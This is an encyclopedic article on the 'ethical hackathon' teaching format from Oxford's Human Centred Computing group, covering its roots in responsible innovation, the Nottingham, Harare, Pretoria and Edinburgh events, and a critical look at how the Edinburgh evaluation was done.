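# Ethical hackathons for teaching responsible innovation: the work of Marina Jirotka, Helena Webb and colleagues

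## How the format grew out of responsible innovation, up to 2017

An ethical hackathon is a short contest in which mixed teams of students design or build a technology. A panel judges them on how they handle its social and ethical effects as well as on the engineering. Marina Jirotka, Helena Webb and Menisha Patel developed the format in the Human Centred Computing group of the University of Oxford's computer science department. They wanted computing students to think about a technology's consequences while still designing it, alongside people from fields such as philosophy, business and the social sciences.

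Ethical hacking is the authorised testing of a computer system's security, in which a specialist breaks in so that the owner can repair the weakness. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cambridge2Cambridge 2017* (2017), a blog report on a student cyber-security contest, describes it as a skill that some competitors had only just begun to learn, and mentions "Licensed Ethical Hacker" as a job they might hold one day. An ethical hackathon is a different activity, and its participants don't need to break into anything. The "hack" in its name comes from "hackathon", and the Oxford group adopted the name only after a legal problem with an earlier one.

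In a conventional hackathon, teams made up mostly of programmers have a day or a weekend to build a working piece of technology. They show it at the end to judges, who assess qualities such as functionality, efficiency and safety. By the time the Oxford group took up the idea, other organisers had already extended the format to health care, civic technology and journalism, and some had dropped the technical element altogether. In *Harnessing Interdisciplinarity to Promote the Ethical Design of AI Systems*, Patel, Webb and colleagues review the complaints that followed, which could also be made about ethical hackathons. Critics found the newer events vague about their scope and unclear about whether they were meant to produce prototypes or build people's abilities. Mixing disciplines also often disappointed, because participants did not know each other's fields and sometimes worked against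 each other.

### Responsible innovation and the AREA framework

The ethical part of the format comes from responsible innovation, also called responsible research and innovation (RRI), which builds reflection on social consequences into research and design from the start. Jirotka, Grimpe, Stahl and colleagues (2017), in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, trace it to debates over nanotechnology, from which it spread to geo-engineering, synthetic biology and eventually computing. Older forms of governance dealt mostly with whether a new product was dangerous. Responsible innovation also covers the purpose of the research and who should have a say in its direction.

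Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave the approach its best-known form in 2013, with four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking through what might follow from a piece of work. Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and motives. Inclusion brings in other people's views, especially those of the public, and responsiveness means changing course in the light of what one learns. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of Britain's computing research, adapted these into four verbs with the acronym AREA:

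- Anticipate the possible outcomes of research and innovation.
- Reflect on motives, processes and products.
- Engage with the relevant stakeholders.
- Act on the issues that this brings to light.

The fourth verb demands the most of designers, because it requires a team to change the design after foreseeing a harm and discussing it with everyone concerned.

Jirotka and colleagues acknowledge several objections. Research is unpredictable, which limits anticipation. People in a pluralist democracy seldom agree on what is acceptable. Stakeholder engagement can serve private ends, and the idea of responsible innovation carries values of its own. They reply that they want to link existing practices, such as participatory design, research ethics and professional codes, rather than impose new rules from above, and they concede that this remains hard to do. This addresses the charge of bureaucracy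 better than the disagreement over values. A contest faces that disagreement too, because its judges have to rank answers to questions on which reasonable people differ.

### What computing researchers told the interviewers

The contest grew out of an effort to learn how these ideas would fare among computer scientists. From 2011 to 2013, investigators at Oxford and De Montfort University ran an EPSRC-funded study of British researchers in information and communications technology (ICT). They interviewed 45 researchers, as well as representatives of industry, civil society and professional bodies, according to *Responsible Innovation* (2014), an article by Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues in the British Computer Society's magazine. The researchers included leading computer scientists and doctoral students, and their fields ranged from artificial intelligence to photonics.

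Many of them had doubts. Some thought it inappropriate even to try to predict the effects of their work, because the risks of basic research appear only in use, and users and companies take applied research in directions that nobody foresaw. Others pointed out that a programmer can release software with hardly any oversight and it can spread widely the same day. Computing projects also divide the work among so many people that it is hard to say who should be responsible for the result. And as systems merge, the purpose of any one piece of research becomes harder to state.

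Jirotka and colleagues sorted these worries under four headings, product, process, people and purpose, which they call the "4 Ps". Pairing each heading with each of the four AREA verbs gives a grid of sixteen cells, each with questions for a research team to ask itself. The fullest version is the *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* from ORBIT, a training body that grew out of this work. A condensed version follows.

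| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Is the planned method acceptable? | Will society want the result, and is it sustainable? | Why do this research at all? | Do the right parties have a place in it? |
| Reflect | How will the team review its own way of working? | What uses and misuses might follow, and what does nobody yet know? | Does the work stir controversy? | Whom does it affect, and who answers if it goes wrong? |
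| Engage | How can a wide range of people take part? | What do those people think of the product? | Do they accept the research agenda? | Who sets the priorities, and for whose benefit? |
| Act | How can the project stay flexible enough to change? | What would make the product socially desirable? | How can the team steer towards a future that people want? | Who matters, and what training do they need? |

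Another observation from the interviews is more directly relevant to teaching. Patel and colleagues, citing a 2013 paper on the study by Grace Eden, Jirotka and Bernd Stahl, report that many of the researchers at first resisted considering the troubling consequences their work might have. Towards the end of many interviews, however, some acknowledged that nobody had ever asked them to do so.

That remark suggests that part of the obstacle was a lack of opportunity. The evidence is thin, though, because Patel and colleagues don't report how many people resisted or how many changed their minds, and some may have softened out of politeness to an interviewer who plainly cared about the subject. Not everyone resisted, either. Jirotka and colleagues found that many researchers welcomed improvements to the existing procedures, and that some were keen to bring social and ethical research into design.

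### Why a contest

A university can prompt researchers to think about consequences in several ways, most commonly through an ethics form. Jirotka and colleagues argue that current ethics review may not cover an innovation's wider effects on society. ORBIT's grid gives their argument some limited support, since ethical approval and informed consent appear as prompts in one of its sixteen cells. Professional codes of conduct also exist, but people have long debated how much such codes can settle.

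A lecture could introduce the sixteen cells but could hardly answer the questions in them, because the answers depend on the particular design. Stahl and colleagues describe the framework as "a matter of discussion and discovery", which requires a group of people and something for them to discuss. They also hoped that responsible innovation would give engineers ideas, though many might expect it to hold them back. A contest suits that hope because it rewards ingenious answers, so students can treat a privacy problem as another problem to solve. Computing students also already know hackathons as something they do for fun.

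Patel and colleagues call the contest a key outcome of the effort to bring responsible innovation into computing. They do not compare it with a lecture or a form, so the argument for it at this stage was that it suited its purpose, and no measured results supported that.

### The format step by step

The general design has stayed much the same across the group's descriptions.

1. The teams are mixed. Computer scientists and engineers work with social scientists, ethicists, business students and others. Webb, in *All posts by Helena Webb*, gives the reason as sharing expertise and learning from one another. Patel and colleagues add that the students should learn how to work together at all, since the two sides usually respect each other's work from a distance.

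2. Each team receives a design task that raises social and ethical questions along with technical ones. The aim is to practise anticipation on a concrete object, before anyone has built it.

3. The teams put a set of questions to their own design. The University of Oxford's *RRI focused Ethical Hackathons to promote improved design* offers examples. Does the technology risk harming its users or other people? Will it reduce their autonomy or undermine their privacy? Will users be able to decide for themselves how it fits into their daily lives? These questions turn a general unease into something a team can check.

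4. The team looks for creative solutions and works them into the design. Depending on the task, it produces a design document, a mock-up or a prototype. Here the students learn to act on what they have noticed, which is the last of the four AREA verbs.

5. The team presents its work and explains how it considered the social and ethical issues and how that thinking changed the design. The students have to give reasons, and the judges get to see reasoning that the object alone might not reveal.

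6. A panel of experts awards prizes. According to Webb, the judges weigh technical quality alongside how well the members worked together to identify and address ethical concerns. The scoring is itself a lesson, because it tells competitive students that ethics counts towards winning.

Stahl and colleagues illustrate responsible innovation in general with an example that shows why its questions go beyond safety. An engineer is working on an emotionally aware robot that will help frail older people stay in their own homes. The engineer feels able to make the robot safe, which is a familiar kind of problem. But relatives and carers can direct some of the robot's actions over the network, and the engineer has no training in assessing how that affects the older person's independence, though someone else in a mixed team might.

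The steps cover three of the AREA verbs well but are weak on engagement. Under the framework, innovators should engage with the people who have a stake in the technology, whereas Patel and colleagues have the students deliberate "as representatives of different stakeholders". A philosophy student can raise the issue of the older person's independence but cannot report what it is like to live with the robot. The group also wanted ethics to count equally with engineering, but it attaches no weights to the criteria in its general descriptions, so the panel would decide whether a clever but careless gadget could win.

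### The Ethicon of May 2017

The earliest recorded event with this design, called "Ethicon", was planned for 13 and 14 May 2017 in Oxford. In the University of Oxford's *Announcing the first ever Ethicon!*, the organisers credited the idea to Jirotka and named Cyber Security Challenge UK as a partner. That organisation had run competitions since 2010 to find talent for the security industry. Each team would have two technical students, from computer science or a related subject, and two non-technical students, from areas such as social science, philosophy or business. Students could apply alone, and the organisers would form the teams in advance.

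Teams had to design a prototype device and consider its effects on issues such as personal security, privacy, surveillance and self-incrimination. They had to build possible solutions to these issues into the design, so that the prototype would be "both functional and socially responsible". Teams would be assessed throughout the two days, and the winners would receive prizes and certificates.

The partners had somewhat different reasons for holding the hackathon. Jirotka said it would give computer scientists and ethics experts a rare chance to work together. Cyber Security Challenge UK was worried about recruitment. The announcement cited a predicted shortfall of 1.8 million security workers by 2022, and Debbie Tunstall, the Challenge's head of education programmes, hoped to attract people who did not think of themselves as technical. The two aims are compatible, but a weekend event could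 attract recruits without teaching them much about responsible design.

Only announcements of the event have come to light, so what happened that weekend is unknown. One is a call for participants in Bodleian Libraries' *Ethics and Cybersecurity hackathon* (2017), which gave 5 May as the deadline for applications. The department's newsletter, *Inspired Research*, would have been a natural place for a report, but neither the summer 2017 issue nor the winter issue mentions the Ethicon. The summer issue has a short article by Webb, Jirotka and Patel on another of their projects, and the winter issue covers the group's work on robots, fake news and a public science festival.

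A University of Oxford news story, *The Ethical Hackathon encapsulates ethics and design challenge* (3 April 2018), adds to the doubt about whether the 2017 Ethicon took place, because it dates the format's debut to February 2018, at the University of Nottingham. The organisers may have cancelled the 2017 weekend, or it may have gone ahead without the writer counting it. Nothing published settles the question, so the 2017 Ethicon is evidence only of what the group planned.

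### From "Ethicon" to "ethical hackathon"

The Nottingham event was part of UnBias, a research project on fairness in online algorithms that the universities of Nottingham, Oxford and Edinburgh ran with EPSRC funding. The summary UnBias (2018) presented that October includes hackathons in the Edinburgh-led strand, which examined how questions of bias and fairness arise when people design algorithms.

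The old name was still in use after that event. Horizon CDT's *UnBias Ethicon!* (2018), a post of 27 March from a doctoral training centre, reports that the UnBias team had run "its first Ethicon". A week later, Oxford's news story called the same event an ethical hackathon. Webb's post on the UnBias site has nearly the same text as the Horizon post but uses the new name, and the change left a grammatical error: "They works as a twist on the traditional hackathon". It also adds a reference to the principles of responsible innovation.

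Patel and colleagues explain that they had carefully chosen the first name to express the commitments behind the format, but had to change it because "a large international organisation" had already claimed it. They name neither the organisation nor the abandoned title, though the posts of spring 2018 leave little doubt that the title was "Ethicon". The new name put the word "hackathon", which suggests an event for people who can program, prominently on every invitation. The group later proposed replacing it with "RI-athon".

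## Two versions tried in early 2018: a week-long class task and a laboratory-equipment contest

The first event that certainly took place was at the University of Nottingham in February 2018. The participants were students at the Horizon doctoral training centre, and the organisers spread the work over a week instead of a weekend.

It opened with an interactive seminar. According to UnBias, the organisers presented case studies of controversies over algorithms on online platforms, including fake news, excessive personalisation and bias in search engines. The group then discussed how to make such systems fairer through better platform design, policy changes, education and self-governance by users. Software engineers directly control only the design, so the students could see early on that some problems might need more than a technical solution.

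The organisers then put the students into teams and asked them to design a new social networking platform committed to the responsible use of algorithms. This is difficult because a large social network carries more posts than anyone can read, so an algorithm has to select which ones each user sees. Selecting posts based on what the user liked before makes the service pleasant, but it can also narrow what that person comes across. After a week, the teams presented their design ideas at a second session and pointed out the features they thought would ensure an ethical approach. A panel of experts chose the winners, who received shopping vouchers.

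The organisers single out one type of solution, alerts within the platform that would make users aware of possible bias and help them overcome it. Such alerts combine design with education, but they leave the biased selection in place and rely on users to notice them and act. The team that proposed them may have had an answer to this weakness, but no published account describes any of the designs in detail.

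The only evidence of how well the event worked is the organisers' impression. They thought all the groups gave strong presentations, and they were impressed by how the students engaged with ethical issues such as bias in personalisation. UnBias later called the event a "success" when announcing its next hackathon. The organisers did not publish the number of students, the judges' scores or any comparison of the students' abilities before and after. Personalisation had been one of the seminar's case studies, so students who raised it a week later may have been applying what they had just heard. That is a reasonable result for a class, but it's weaker evidence of anticipation than if they had raised a problem nobody had mentioned to them.

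### The LabHack in Harare

In June 2018 Webb and Jirotka took part in a very different version of the ethical hackathon in Zimbabwe, where students had to make laboratory equipment. Louise Bezuidenhout, a sociologist of science then at Oxford, had devised it with Webb and called it the LabHackathon, or LabHack.

As Webb, Nurse and colleagues (2019) explain in *Lab Hackathons to Overcome Laboratory Equipment Shortages in Africa*, large numbers of African students often have to share a single piece of equipment. Manufacturers in richer countries make most of the equipment on the market and design it for their own conditions, so it is often hard to use, maintain and repair in Africa. Bezuidenhout writes in The Conversation that a teaching laboratory in a rich country may have dozens of polymerase chain reaction (PCR) machines, which copy a sample of DNA until there is enough to study. An African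 department may have one per laboratory, or none, so its students work in groups or watch a tutor demonstrate.

The organisers hoped open hardware could help. Makers of open hardware publish their designs so that anyone can study, change and build them. LabHack teams were to draw on such designs and then publish their own.

Each team had to cover at least four disciplines from a list that included computer science, mechanical or electrical engineering, the life or natural sciences, economics, marketing and other social sciences. The list did not include philosophy, which the organisers of the 2017 Ethicon had wanted in their teams. The contest was meant for undergraduates, but young hobbyists also signed up, and Bezuidenhout mentions a high-school team.

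Teams could choose among four challenges:

- a magnetic stirrer, which mixes a liquid by spinning a small magnetic bar inside it
- a PCR machine
- a bench-top centrifuge
- an open challenge, for any other equipment of similar use and difficulty.

The organisers had looked for equipment that teaching laboratories often use, that combines hardware with software, and that students could realistically build cheaply. Entries in the open challenge included a digital microscope and a vessel for growing cells. Every team received an Arduino kit, built around a small programmable circuit board that can control motors and read sensors. The teams paid for everything else themselves.

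Unlike most hackathons, LabHack required teams to do much of the building before they arrived. Webb and colleagues explain that this would let teams improve a design over several attempts and learn the skills they lacked, let judges read the documents in advance, and leave room for teaching during the weekend.

Thirteen teams registered, with an average of six members, and eleven came to the Harare Institute of Technology on 8–10 June. More than 150 people attended, including observers from local schools and universities. The institute's report, *World Renowned Universities Descend On HIT For Inaugural Lab Hackathon*, gives twelve teams and the dates 10–12 June. The earlier dates are more likely because they fit the paper's Friday-to-Sunday programme and match the University of Oxford's project page, *Ethical hackathon for improved R&D capacity*.

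The teams showed their prototypes on the Saturday and again on the Sunday, and many worked through the night in between. They also attended sessions on 3D printing, using an Arduino and building a $10 microscope. The judges considered build quality, documentation quality, how easily others could reproduce the design, and frugality. The best prototype and the best documentation each won a $100 equipment voucher, and there were smaller prizes for other merits.

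### A centrifuge from a food mixer

A team that turned a food mixer into a centrifuge won the prize for the most frugal design. The Harare Institute of Technology identifies them as Team BioNova, led by Tendai Gukuta.

A centrifuge spins tubes of liquid so fast that the denser material collects at the far end of each tube. It needs a motor, a rotor to hold the tubes, controls for speed and time, and a casing. A food mixer is a good starting point because it already has a motor built to spin things. The team then had to work out how to hold the tubes in balance and control the spin.

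The other criteria are harder for such a machine to meet. Mixers are common, so another school could probably find one, but a different model may run at a different speed. Laboratory procedures depend on how hard the machine spins the sample, so the documents would have to explain how to measure and adjust the speed. Webb and colleagues report that the teams in general still needed help calibrating their equipment and making their plans good enough for others to follow. The published accounts don't give the mixer centrifuge's speed or cost, so how well it would have served a class is unknown.

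The listed criteria don't include safety, although a rotor that comes loose at speed can hurt someone. The judges may have counted safety under quality of build.

Two other centrifuges won prizes. A team of local hobbyists won the award for best prototype with a centrifuge whose casing was mostly plywood and cardboard. Students from Zimbabwe's National University of Science and Technology (NUST) won the documentation prize for a PCR machine and a centrifuge that ran on a toy car's motor.

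Webb and colleagues say that the working prototypes often cost less than $100, where commercial versions would typically cost thousands. Bezuidenhout says that no team spent more than $100. The saving is large either way, but the comparison is slightly too favourable to the prototypes because it leaves out the students' labour and the calibration a buyer expects of a commercial machine. A rough machine may still be a great improvement for a class that would otherwise watch a demonstration. The host institute reports that every team built something that worked, but nobody published measurements of how the machines performed.

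### What the organisers learned

The organisers chose the first weekend after university exams so that students would be free. But the students were supposed to build in the weeks before, while they were revising, and many had less time for building than they wanted.

Planning the event from Britain caused other difficulties. Transferring money and communicating with local organisations were complicated, and Webb and colleagues recommend giving local staff formal roles in future. The contest was planned for March, but the organisers postponed it because of uncertainty after Zimbabwe's political upheaval of November 2017. Unexpected customs duties raised the cost of the ten-dollar microscope. Much of the hardware for the workshops was not on sale in Harare, so the organisers improvised with other materials, as their participants routinely did.

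Few participants had heard of open hardware before. This mattered more than the customs bill, because the plan depended on teams using other people's published designs and then adding their own. The project's website displayed some of the winning documents, but Webb and colleagues accept that the teams needed further support before others could reproduce the equipment. At that stage the teams had working machines, but the hoped-for wider benefit had not yet followed.

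In the messages that Webb and colleagues print, participants warmly thank the organisers for the chance to learn and for taking young innovators seriously. None of the messages mentions ethics or responsibility, but they are thank-you notes rather than survey answers, so they can't show whether participants learned anything about either.

### Later LabHacks

The Southern Africa Network for Biosciences (SANBio), which had helped with the pilot, ran a second, smaller LabHack in Pretoria in November 2018. Bezuidenhout and Webb, on a University of Oxford web page, list five teams from Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe, and NUST (2018) puts the number of students at 17. The Namibian team won with a centrifuge made from the metal of a car door and the motor of a discarded fan. Bezuidenhout and Webb say second place went to a team from Botswana for a PCR machine powered by part of an old computer,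 but NUST says it went to its own students, who had also built a PCR machine.

The NUST team had three members from branches of engineering and one from applied chemistry. That mix would not have met the Harare rule on disciplines, so the organisers had either relaxed the rule or stopped enforcing it. The contest had moved some way from the Oxford group's original aim of bringing engineers and social scientists together.

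In a funding bid for 2022, LabHack and SANBio refer to a regional contest in 2020 with participants from South Africa, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Malawi, and say the pandemic then stopped their plans. But they also date the Harare pilot to 2019 and leave out the 2018 Pretoria event. The "2020" contest may be the Pretoria one with the wrong year, although the lists of countries don't match.

The bid proposed a two-day event in Pretoria for about ten teams and 50 students, and addressed some of the pilot's weaknesses. Teams would receive money for materials as well as Arduino kits, so that poorer students could take part. Each team would have a "hot seat" session with an expert to prepare its documents for a public repository. Teams would now have to include three disciplines rather than four, and at least one woman.

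The funder was the Gathering for Open Science Hardware (GOSH), an international network. *2022 GOSH Regional Events Funding*, by Johns, lists the bid among five winners, each awarded $9,910. Nobody seems to have published an account of the event. The regional reports at GOSH's meeting that October do not include one, but they also omit two of the other winners, so the LabHack may still have gone ahead.

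### Two places to put the ethics

The task in Nottingham was itself an ethical problem, because a team could not design a social network committed to responsible algorithms without saying what "responsible" meant. The organisers in Harare had already answered most of that question by deciding that cheap, open equipment suited to local needs was worth making. Teams could meet that standard by building well and spending little, so a student could do excellent work without ever discussing social consequences.

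The sources differ on whether the Harare judges assessed responsibility separately. It isn't among the four criteria in the 2019 paper, but Bezuidenhout and Webb write on a University of Oxford page that LabHack prototypes are assessed on "responsible design", along with design integrity, frugality and ingenuity. They are describing LabHacks in general, so this may reflect an intention or a later practice. None of the prizes named in the accounts was for responsibility. The judges most likely treated it as part of frugality and openness, if they considered it at all.

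LabHack did better on engagement, the weakest part of the general format. Many of its students in southern Africa were among the people the technology affected, whereas students in Oxford or Nottingham might have to imagine such people. Clifford Mutsave, the captain of the Zimbabwean team in Pretoria, told NUST that the team's members had been "victims of theoretical lessons" on laboratory equipment at school. That experience gave them firsthand knowledge of the shortage that role-play could not have provided.

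The two events also differed in what judges could check. In Harare, they could see whether a centrifuge spun. In Nottingham, an alert shown on a presentation slide could sound convincing even if users would ignore it. The Nottingham task therefore tested the students' reasoning about ethics but could not test their solutions, while the Harare contest did roughly the reverse.

Both events gave teams more time than an ordinary weekend contest. A week is long enough to drop a first idea, look something up and argue about it again. In Harare the extra time made the hardware possible, since few beginners could design, build and debug a PCR machine in two days. Exams limited this benefit, because extra time helps only if students are free to use it. Working at home also favours teams with money and tools, and it prevents judges from seeing the teamwork they assess in the general format.

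Extra time helps teams with ethics only if they consider the ethical questions before they start designing. The Nottingham students had their seminar first and then a week to use it. In Harare, Webb, Bezuidenhout and a speaker from ORBIT gave talks on responsible innovation at the event, when the teams had already built most of their machines. The University of Oxford's call for entries, *Researchers in Computer Science looking for creative Zimbabwean students!*, had advertised talks on responsible design as one of the weekend's attractions. A team that learned something important from the talks had one night to change its prototype, but would have had weeks if the same material had come with the Arduino kits.

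## The Edinburgh weekend of 2018 and what its evaluation found

About three weeks after the Harare contest, the UnBias team held a weekend event in Edinburgh, the only ethical hackathon with a published evaluation. Patel and colleagues place it in an unnamed British city in the summer of 2018, but they print the same challenge that Davoust (2018), in *Unbias Hackathon*, gives for 30 June and 1 July at Codebase, an Edinburgh centre for technology start-ups. Product Forge, a local events company, helped run the event.

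About 50 people applied and 30 came, all of them students except one professional programmer. The organisers wrote in a listing, *Unbias hackathon*, that they took applications before releasing tickets to get a diverse audience. Seven participants studied computer science, five artificial intelligence and one data science. Three studied innovation, technology and law, and two studied digital society. Film directing, accounting and finance, cognitive science, and economics and media had one student each. Patel and colleagues listed the remaining eight as "others", so the exact balance between technical and non-technical participants is unknown.

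The organisers asked small teams to build tools that would "empower users in their online lives". Teams could follow their own interests and take on fake news, biased algorithms, the profit-driven measures that guide online services, or the "filter bubbles" that form when a service shows people only what it expects them to like. Every suggested topic was a good cause, so a team could easily suppose that it had dealt with ethics just by picking one.

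Three speakers gave talks on ethics in the digital age, interfaces designed to be addictive, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. UnBias's published timetable put only the ethics talk before the teams formed. It scheduled the GDPR talk for Saturday evening, after each team had pitched its idea to the mentors. If the organisers kept to this plan, teams heard about the legal limits on personal data only after a day's work on their tools.

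Nine mentors helped over the two days: three academics, four professional programmers and two data scientists. They held regular feedback sessions, and teams could ask for help at any time. The teams worked on their own for five to eight hours on Saturday and up to four on Sunday, so none had more than about twelve hours to choose a problem and build something. Under the timetable, each team then had two minutes to present, with further questions only for shortlisted teams.

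### Criteria and winners

The judges came from academia, industry and the arts. The organisers showed the teams the five judging criteria in advance:

- Relevance: does the work address an important ethical problem?
- Grounding: does the solution have a solid basis in ethical principles?
- Business case: would the system be economically viable?
- Design and user experience: is the interface good?
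- Technical excellence: how close is the tool to implementation?

Only two of the five criteria, relevance and grounding, concern ethics directly. Patel and colleagues do not say how the criteria were weighted. If all five counted equally, ethics would make up 40% of the score, somewhat short of the equal standing the group wanted for it.

A team could also largely meet both ethical criteria just by choosing the right project. Neither criterion covers whether the tool itself might do harm, or whether ethical thinking had changed its design. None of the five criteria covers working well across disciplines, which the group's general format includes in the judging. Technical excellence depends on how close the tool is to being finished, which rewards time spent on code.

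The first prize went to a tool that helps large companies search their past hiring for signs of discrimination. A Facebook plug-in that makes the site less addictive came second, and a tool that checks whether websites comply with the GDPR came third. UnBias had advertised vouchers worth £100, £50 and £20 for each member of the winning teams, and a separate prize for work on children's rights, which Patel and colleagues do not mention. The plug-in and the GDPR checker dealt with the subjects of two of the talks, which may have prompted them. But the GDPR had come into force only five weeks earlier, so a team could have thought of it without the talks.

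### What the questionnaires can show

Participants could fill in one questionnaire at the start and another at the end. The researchers also took notes on what they observed and interviewed some participants for 10 to 15 minutes each, though they don't report how many.

| Questionnaires returned | People | Share of the 30 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 13 | 43% |
| Closing | 8 | 27% |
| Both | 5 | 17% |
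| At least one | 16 | 53% |

The opening questionnaire mostly covered participants' backgrounds. Of the 13 respondents, six had never attended a hackathon and six had taken an ethics module. In the closing questionnaire, seven of the eight respondents rated their enjoyment at 7 or more out of 10, and all eight rated their interest that high. Their scores for the event's relevance to their own studies or work ranged from 5 to 10.

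Only one reported question, included in both questionnaires, measured change. People rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were about building ethical issues into their own work. Of the five people who answered both times, four gave a higher score at the end, and the final scores ranged from 7 to 10. Patel and colleagues cite this to support their view that the weekend deepened participants' understanding of ethical issues.

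Five people's ratings are too few for that. If the weekend had no effect and each person's second score was as likely to fall as to rise, at least four of the five would still rise about 19% of the time (6 of the 32 possible patterns). The 25 people without a pair of scores are a bigger problem, because the share of all participants who gained confidence could be anywhere from 13%, if only those four did, to 97%, if everyone did except the fifth. People who stay to fill in a form on a Sunday afternoon are also probably happier with the weekend than those who don't.

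Even a full set of answers would not show what caused any rise in confidence, because there was no comparison group. An ordinary hackathon or a good lecture might have raised it just as much. Confidence is also a poor measure of skill. A student who discovers how hard it is to say what is fair might sensibly report less confidence on Sunday than on Saturday.

The weakness is common in the field. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computing students' job searches, notes that most evaluations of ethics teaching in computing rely on students' self-reports. Padiyath, Guzdial and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, tested a more careful questionnaire on samples of 474 and 464 computing students and professionals. Those who had taken computing ethics courses scored higher on some aspects of ethical reflection, but they also believed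 more strongly in technological solutions to social problems. A single confidence score could not detect such a side effect, which seems a real possibility at an event that asks students to answer each social problem with a tool.

The interviews and observations are better evidence, particularly of what went wrong. UnBias lists Webb and Patel, the paper's first two authors, as mentors, so they were assessing an event they had helped to run. Their criticisms are easier to believe because they had reason to be kind to it. But they describe the problems with words such as "often" and "typically" and give no counts.

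### Ethics gave way to coding

Teams discussed ethics throughout the weekend, but especially while deciding what to build. After that, most put the technical work first. When mentors reminded them about ethics, the teams often considered it only briefly before going back to the tool. One social science student recalled a teammate who said "I just love programming" and didn't want to think about other things.

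Patel and colleagues also cite the professional programmer, who was "less interested in business planning", as someone who had confused ethics with business. That reading is doubtful, because the business case was one of the five criteria and the programmer may have been referring to it.

The teams' behaviour made sense given the deadline and the criteria. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), which draws on 70 ethics workshops, reports similar behaviour at work. Teams under pressure to deliver treated ethical questions as a luxury unless the questions affected their immediate task. They tended to postpone taking part when it mattered most, unless a team member explained the consequences of an ethical failure.

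One social sciences student at the Edinburgh weekend was in a team whose project used activity on Twitter. It is unclear from the interview exactly what the team built. The student said it "made a bad Twitter account to calculate activity of the comments", which could mean that it measured the activity of suspicious accounts or that it set one up. The student wondered whether the team had any right to use the data, since Twitter's terms did not allow access to private posts. The student never brought this up, because the team could not do the project if the worry was justified, and told the interviewer that the situation was "quite embarrassing".

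The mixed team partly worked as the organisers intended, because a student from outside computing noticed a possible problem with the design. In the AREA framework's terms, the student anticipated and reflected. But the student never told the team about the concern, so the team could not act on it. Raising it would also have been difficult, since the others might have had to give up their project with only hours left because of an objection from someone who probably wasn't writing the code.

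The student seems to have seen only two options, keeping quiet or ending the project, but there may have been others. A mentor could have helped the team find out which posts it was allowed to use. The organisers' list of possible sources, UnBias' *datasets and apis*, also included an existing collection of tweets. And if the team was using only public posts, the concern may have been mistaken. The team would have learned something from any of these answers, and the event was meant to start such conversations.

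This is one student's account, and nobody knows how many others kept similar doubts to themselves. But it shows how easily the other methods could miss the problem. An observer would have noticed nothing, and the student could honestly have reported more confidence about ethics at the end of the weekend.

### Who did the work

Technical participants usually led the teams. They often formed subgroups to write the code and left the others with less useful jobs, such as making logos. Technical and non-technical members sometimes went long periods without speaking to each other, and the technical members rarely asked the others to explain their fields. One law student felt like "the weak link".

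The way the teams formed may have made this worse. For an Ethicon announced for May 2017, the Oxford group planned to form balanced teams itself, whereas the Edinburgh organisers planned a "speed-dating" session on Saturday morning. One participant with a social science background ended up with three classmates and found it hard to follow or join their technical discussions.

However, Edinburgh Law School (2018) announced that two of its master's students were on the winning team. It describes the team's product as a way to distinguish discriminatory decisions in hiring and promotion from those with valid ethical and legal reasons. This distinction is partly legal, so the students' knowledge probably mattered to the design. The school had an interest in publicising its students' success, and a prize can't show how a team divided its work, but at least one team with non-programmers did very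 well.

Patel and colleagues do not identify the law students they quote, who may have been on other teams. One of them had told the team that employers choose applicants with "ethnic names" less often than those with white names, and described this as help with "background issues". Supplying a problem for a team to work on is a large contribution, so some non-technical students may have been more useful than they felt. A computer science student similarly thought that a team of only programmers would have written more code but neglected the question of what problem it was trying to solve.

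### Newcomers and veterans

Some technical participants had been to as many as seven hackathons, while many of the others had never attended one. The newcomers did not know how a hackathon works, and one law student "was waiting for more instructions" after the teams went to their rooms. The veterans expected an ordinary hackathon. A computer science student's team worried that it would have nothing to demonstrate at the end, until it looked at the judging sheet and saw that other things counted too.

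Patel and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of confusion reinforced each other. Newcomers looked to the veterans for guidance, and the veterans guided them towards the sort of event they knew, where coding comes first. This is plausible, but the study can't rule out other explanations. The veterans were mostly the people who could program, so they might have taken charge of a building task anyway.

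### Was the event a success?

Patel and colleagues call the event a success, "given the complexities of bringing together different disciplines". They cite good attendance, the range of subjects, the participants' enthusiasm and the many instances of collaboration they saw. They had set out to build ethics into the hackathon format, to treat it as equal to the technical issues in the task, and to have people from different disciplines work together and learn from one another.

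By their own account, they did not achieve equality in practice. Ethics was part of the event from the recruitment material onwards, but it largely dropped out during building. The evidence on teamwork is mixed. One law student was unsure of having learned anything about ethics itself but had learned how people from other fields approach it, a modest example of peer learning. Members of the teams that split into coders and logo-makers had much less chance to learn from one another.

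The favourable verdict is consistent with the criticisms if "success" means that the organisers attracted a varied group, kept it interested and got it talking about ethics, but not if it means that the event met its objectives. Most of the positive evidence concerns success in the first sense, so it is more useful to an organiser who wants a popular weekend than to a teacher who wants students to design differently.

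### The proposed remedies

Patel and colleagues end with three reasonable suggestions, which they based on the weekend's problems but did not test.

They would replace the name "ethical hackathon" with "RI-athon", mainly to correct participants' expectations. They object that the old name implies that ethics can be "hacked", and that it raises the standing of anyone who has been to a hackathon before. Research on other events gives some support to their concern about the word. *Bridging the Quantum Divide* (Bayeh, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which women hesitated to attend hackathons because they expected a hostile, competitive and male-dominated setting, as well as suggestions to use words such as "designathon" instead. But that evidence is about who attends, and the trouble in Edinburgh began after a mixed group had arrived.

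The new name has its own drawback, since "RI" means nothing to a student who has never heard of responsible innovation. The organisers had advertised the Edinburgh event simply as a "Hackathon", intended "to engage the tech community", so participants may have paid little attention to the phrase "ethical hackathon". Clearer publicity might have helped as much as a new name.

Their second suggestion, short case-study exercises before the main task, addresses the neglect of ethics during the building. In Edinburgh, the organisers told students that ethics was central but never showed them how to apply it to a design. In an exercise based on a problem like the Twitter one, students could list the data a tool needs, check whether they may use it, and work out what to change if they may not. A team that had practised this might treat an objection as a normal part of the work. The weakness is the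 timing, because teams paid less attention to ethics after choosing their projects, and by then they may no longer be applying what they practised on Saturday morning. A compulsory check halfway through the building might help more.

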